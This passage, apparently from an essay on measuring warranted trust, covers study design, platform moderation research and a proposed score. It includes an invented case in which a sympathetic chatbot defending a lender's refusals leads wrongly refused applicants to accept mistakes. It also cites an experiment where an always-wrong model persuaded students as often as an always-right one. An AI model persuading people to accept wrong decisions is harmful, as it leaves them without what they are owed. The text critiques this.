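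A small study that finds no significant difference between two features therefore can't show that they are interchangeable. Suppose a lender gives 100 refused applicants a better letter and another 100 a phone call, and average trust is 0.1 points higher after the call. With the same spread, the margin of error is about 0.5 points either way, so the call could be anywhere from 0.4 points worse than the letter to 0.6 points better. Both figures are larger than the whole effect of a hearing in the bail experiment.

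To show that the letter is good enough, the lender should decide how much trust it is willing to lose by dropping the call. It then needs enough people for the entire margin of error around the measured difference to fall within that limit. If the limit is 0.1 points, this takes about 5,000 people, even if the measured difference is zero. To see whether the call adds anything to the letter, the lender would also need a group that gets both.

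Many organisations will not get that many answers. A lender that refuses 10,000 people and hears back from 10% has 1,000 responses, too few to reliably detect even the simplest effect in the table. It can improve its chances by also asking about trust on the application form. If people's earlier answers correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier ones roughly halves the number of people needed. A lender that still has too few should test one large change, such as a full conversation with a loan officer against no conversation, and leave finer comparisons to bigger organisations.

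### What people do afterwards

Tracking people's behaviour costs little because the organisation already has the records, and it covers people who ignore surveys. A lender could count how many refused applicants apply again, close their accounts or recommend the lender to someone. Social media platforms have used this approach most, mostly by checking whether users break the rules again after having a post removed.

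Tyler, Katsaros and colleagues (2021), in *Social media governance*, studied Facebook users whose posts the platform had removed. Those who were taught about the rules in the following week were less likely to have later posts removed. This suggests that information can change behaviour, but it doesn't show that a two-way exchange would, or that anyone's trust increased.

Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, surveyed 10,487 people who had recently broken Twitter's rules and had to delete the offending post before they could use the platform again. Over the next 90 days, 22% broke a rule again. Those who thought the process had been fair were slightly less likely to do so, with a standardised coefficient of −0.05, where 0 means no relationship. Even with past violations included, the model explained only 3% of the variation in later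 rule-breaking.

Everyone in the Twitter survey had lost. Overall fairness was more closely associated with their ratings of the process (0.52) than with their agreement with the decision (0.35), which supports the view that people who lose care about procedure. But the researchers measured the process with seven questions and agreement with only one, and a more precise measure tends to show a stronger association. The survey also included no winners, so the researchers couldn't tell whether losers care more than winners do.

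Of the seven features of the process, being treated with respect had the strongest link to overall fairness, at 0.64, followed by understanding the reason for the removal. Having a chance to give one's point of view had the weakest, at 0.42. However, no one from Twitter communicated directly with these users during the process, so the survey provides little evidence of how they would have reacted to a real exchange, or of whether respect and reasons matter more than dialogue.

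In a 2025 study of Nextdoor users by Katsaros, Nobo and Tyler, perceived fairness did not predict less rule-breaking. According to *Psychology of Content Moderation*, a set of course notes, they surveyed 1,004 people whose content had been removed and 2,536 who had reported other people's content. Those who felt fairly treated visited the site and reported content slightly more often afterwards, but they were no less likely to have content removed again (−0.032, p = 0.53).

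The researchers suggest that Nextdoor may differ because volunteer neighbours make many of the decisions, so people may not hold the platform responsible. A simpler possibility is that the Nextdoor estimate is too imprecise to show a difference. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, so the result is compatible with no relationship and with one as strong as Twitter's. About a third of the people with removed content did not remember the removal, which would weaken any relationship. Perceived fairness seems to have at most a small connection with later rule-breaking on these platforms.

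Neither survey shows that fair treatment changes behaviour, because people inclined to follow rules may also be inclined to see them as fair. Only 5.6% of the people who saw Twitter's invitation started the survey, and they may not resemble the rest. A randomised trial that follows everyone's records would avoid both problems. In *Online Content Moderation*, Katsaros, Kim and Tyler (2023) review recent research and argue that platforms can build voice, explanation and respect into moderation by algorithms. Platforms could test this by giving a random group of users a chance to reply before a removal becomes final.

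Behaviour is still an imperfect sign of trust. People may return to a site because their neighbours use it, or stop appealing because they expect to lose. Even if they do trust an organisation more, their visits and answers don't show whether they have good reason to.

### Measuring warranted trust

If people's trust is warranted, they should accept an organisation's correct decisions more often than its wrong ones. A lender can measure this with a simple subtraction:

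warranted trust score = share of correct decisions that people accept − share of wrong decisions that people accept

A refused applicant counts as accepting the decision if she says, when asked, that she thinks it was right and does not want a review. Asking whether she thinks it was right excludes people who decline a review only because they have given up. Independent reviewers then check a sample of files to determine which refusals were correct. They should not know who had a conversation or who accepted the decision, because knowing either could influence their judgement.

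A score of 100 percentage points would mean that people accept all of the lender's correct decisions and none of its wrong ones. A score of zero means that they accept correct and wrong decisions equally often.

In this invented example, a lender randomly assigns refused applicants to three groups of 2,000. In each group, 1,900 refusals are correct and 100 are wrong. The first group gets only a letter. The second also talks to a friendly chatbot that lets them talk, offers sympathy and defends the refusal. The third talks to a chatbot that goes through the facts with them and points out any apparent errors.

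| | Correct refusals accepted | Wrong refusals accepted | Score | All refusals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 59% |
| Friendly conversation | 75% | 55% | 20 points | 74% |
| Conversation that checks facts | 75% | 25% | 50 points | 72.5% |

The friendly conversation raises acceptance by 15 percentage points, whether the refusal was correct or wrong. The score stays at 20 points, so applicants are no better at telling correct refusals from wrong ones. The lender benefits, because 285 fewer people dispute a correct refusal. But 15 more of the 100 wrongly refused people accept the mistake and are likely to go without a loan they should have had.

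If the lender looked only at overall acceptance, it would choose the friendly chatbot, which beats the fact-checking one by 1.5 points. The friendly chatbot could easily do better on a trust questionnaire too. The score shows the difference between them because a procedure's score falls when people accept a mistake.

Jones and colleagues' experiment came close to the worst case, because when students received no feedback, an always-wrong model persuaded them about as often as an always-right one.

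Alongside the score, the lender should publish the shares of correct and wrong refusals that applicants accept, because very different shares can produce the same score. A lender whose applicants accept 95% of correct refusals and 75% of wrong ones scores 20 points, as does one whose applicants accept 25% and 5%. The first lender's applicants accept most wrong refusals, while the second's dispute most refusals, including correct ones.

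Precise estimates are also hard to get, because wrong decisions are usually rare. With 100 wrong refusals in each group, the difference between the two groups' rates of accepting them has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. If 5% of refusals are wrong, reviewers must read about 2,000 refused files per group to find 100. A lender can start more cheaply with volunteers who submit test applications, some of which it deliberately decides wrongly. The volunteers have less at stake than real applicants, but the lender knows which decisions are wrong and can include many of them.

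The score also depends on what the reviewers count as correct. Reviewers who checked Robodebt's demands against its own averaging rule would have passed many debts that had no legal basis, and would have treated the people who disputed them as unreasonable. Reviewers need to check decisions against the law and the person's actual circumstances. They should record objections to the rule separately, since these can be right even when the software has applied the rule correctly.
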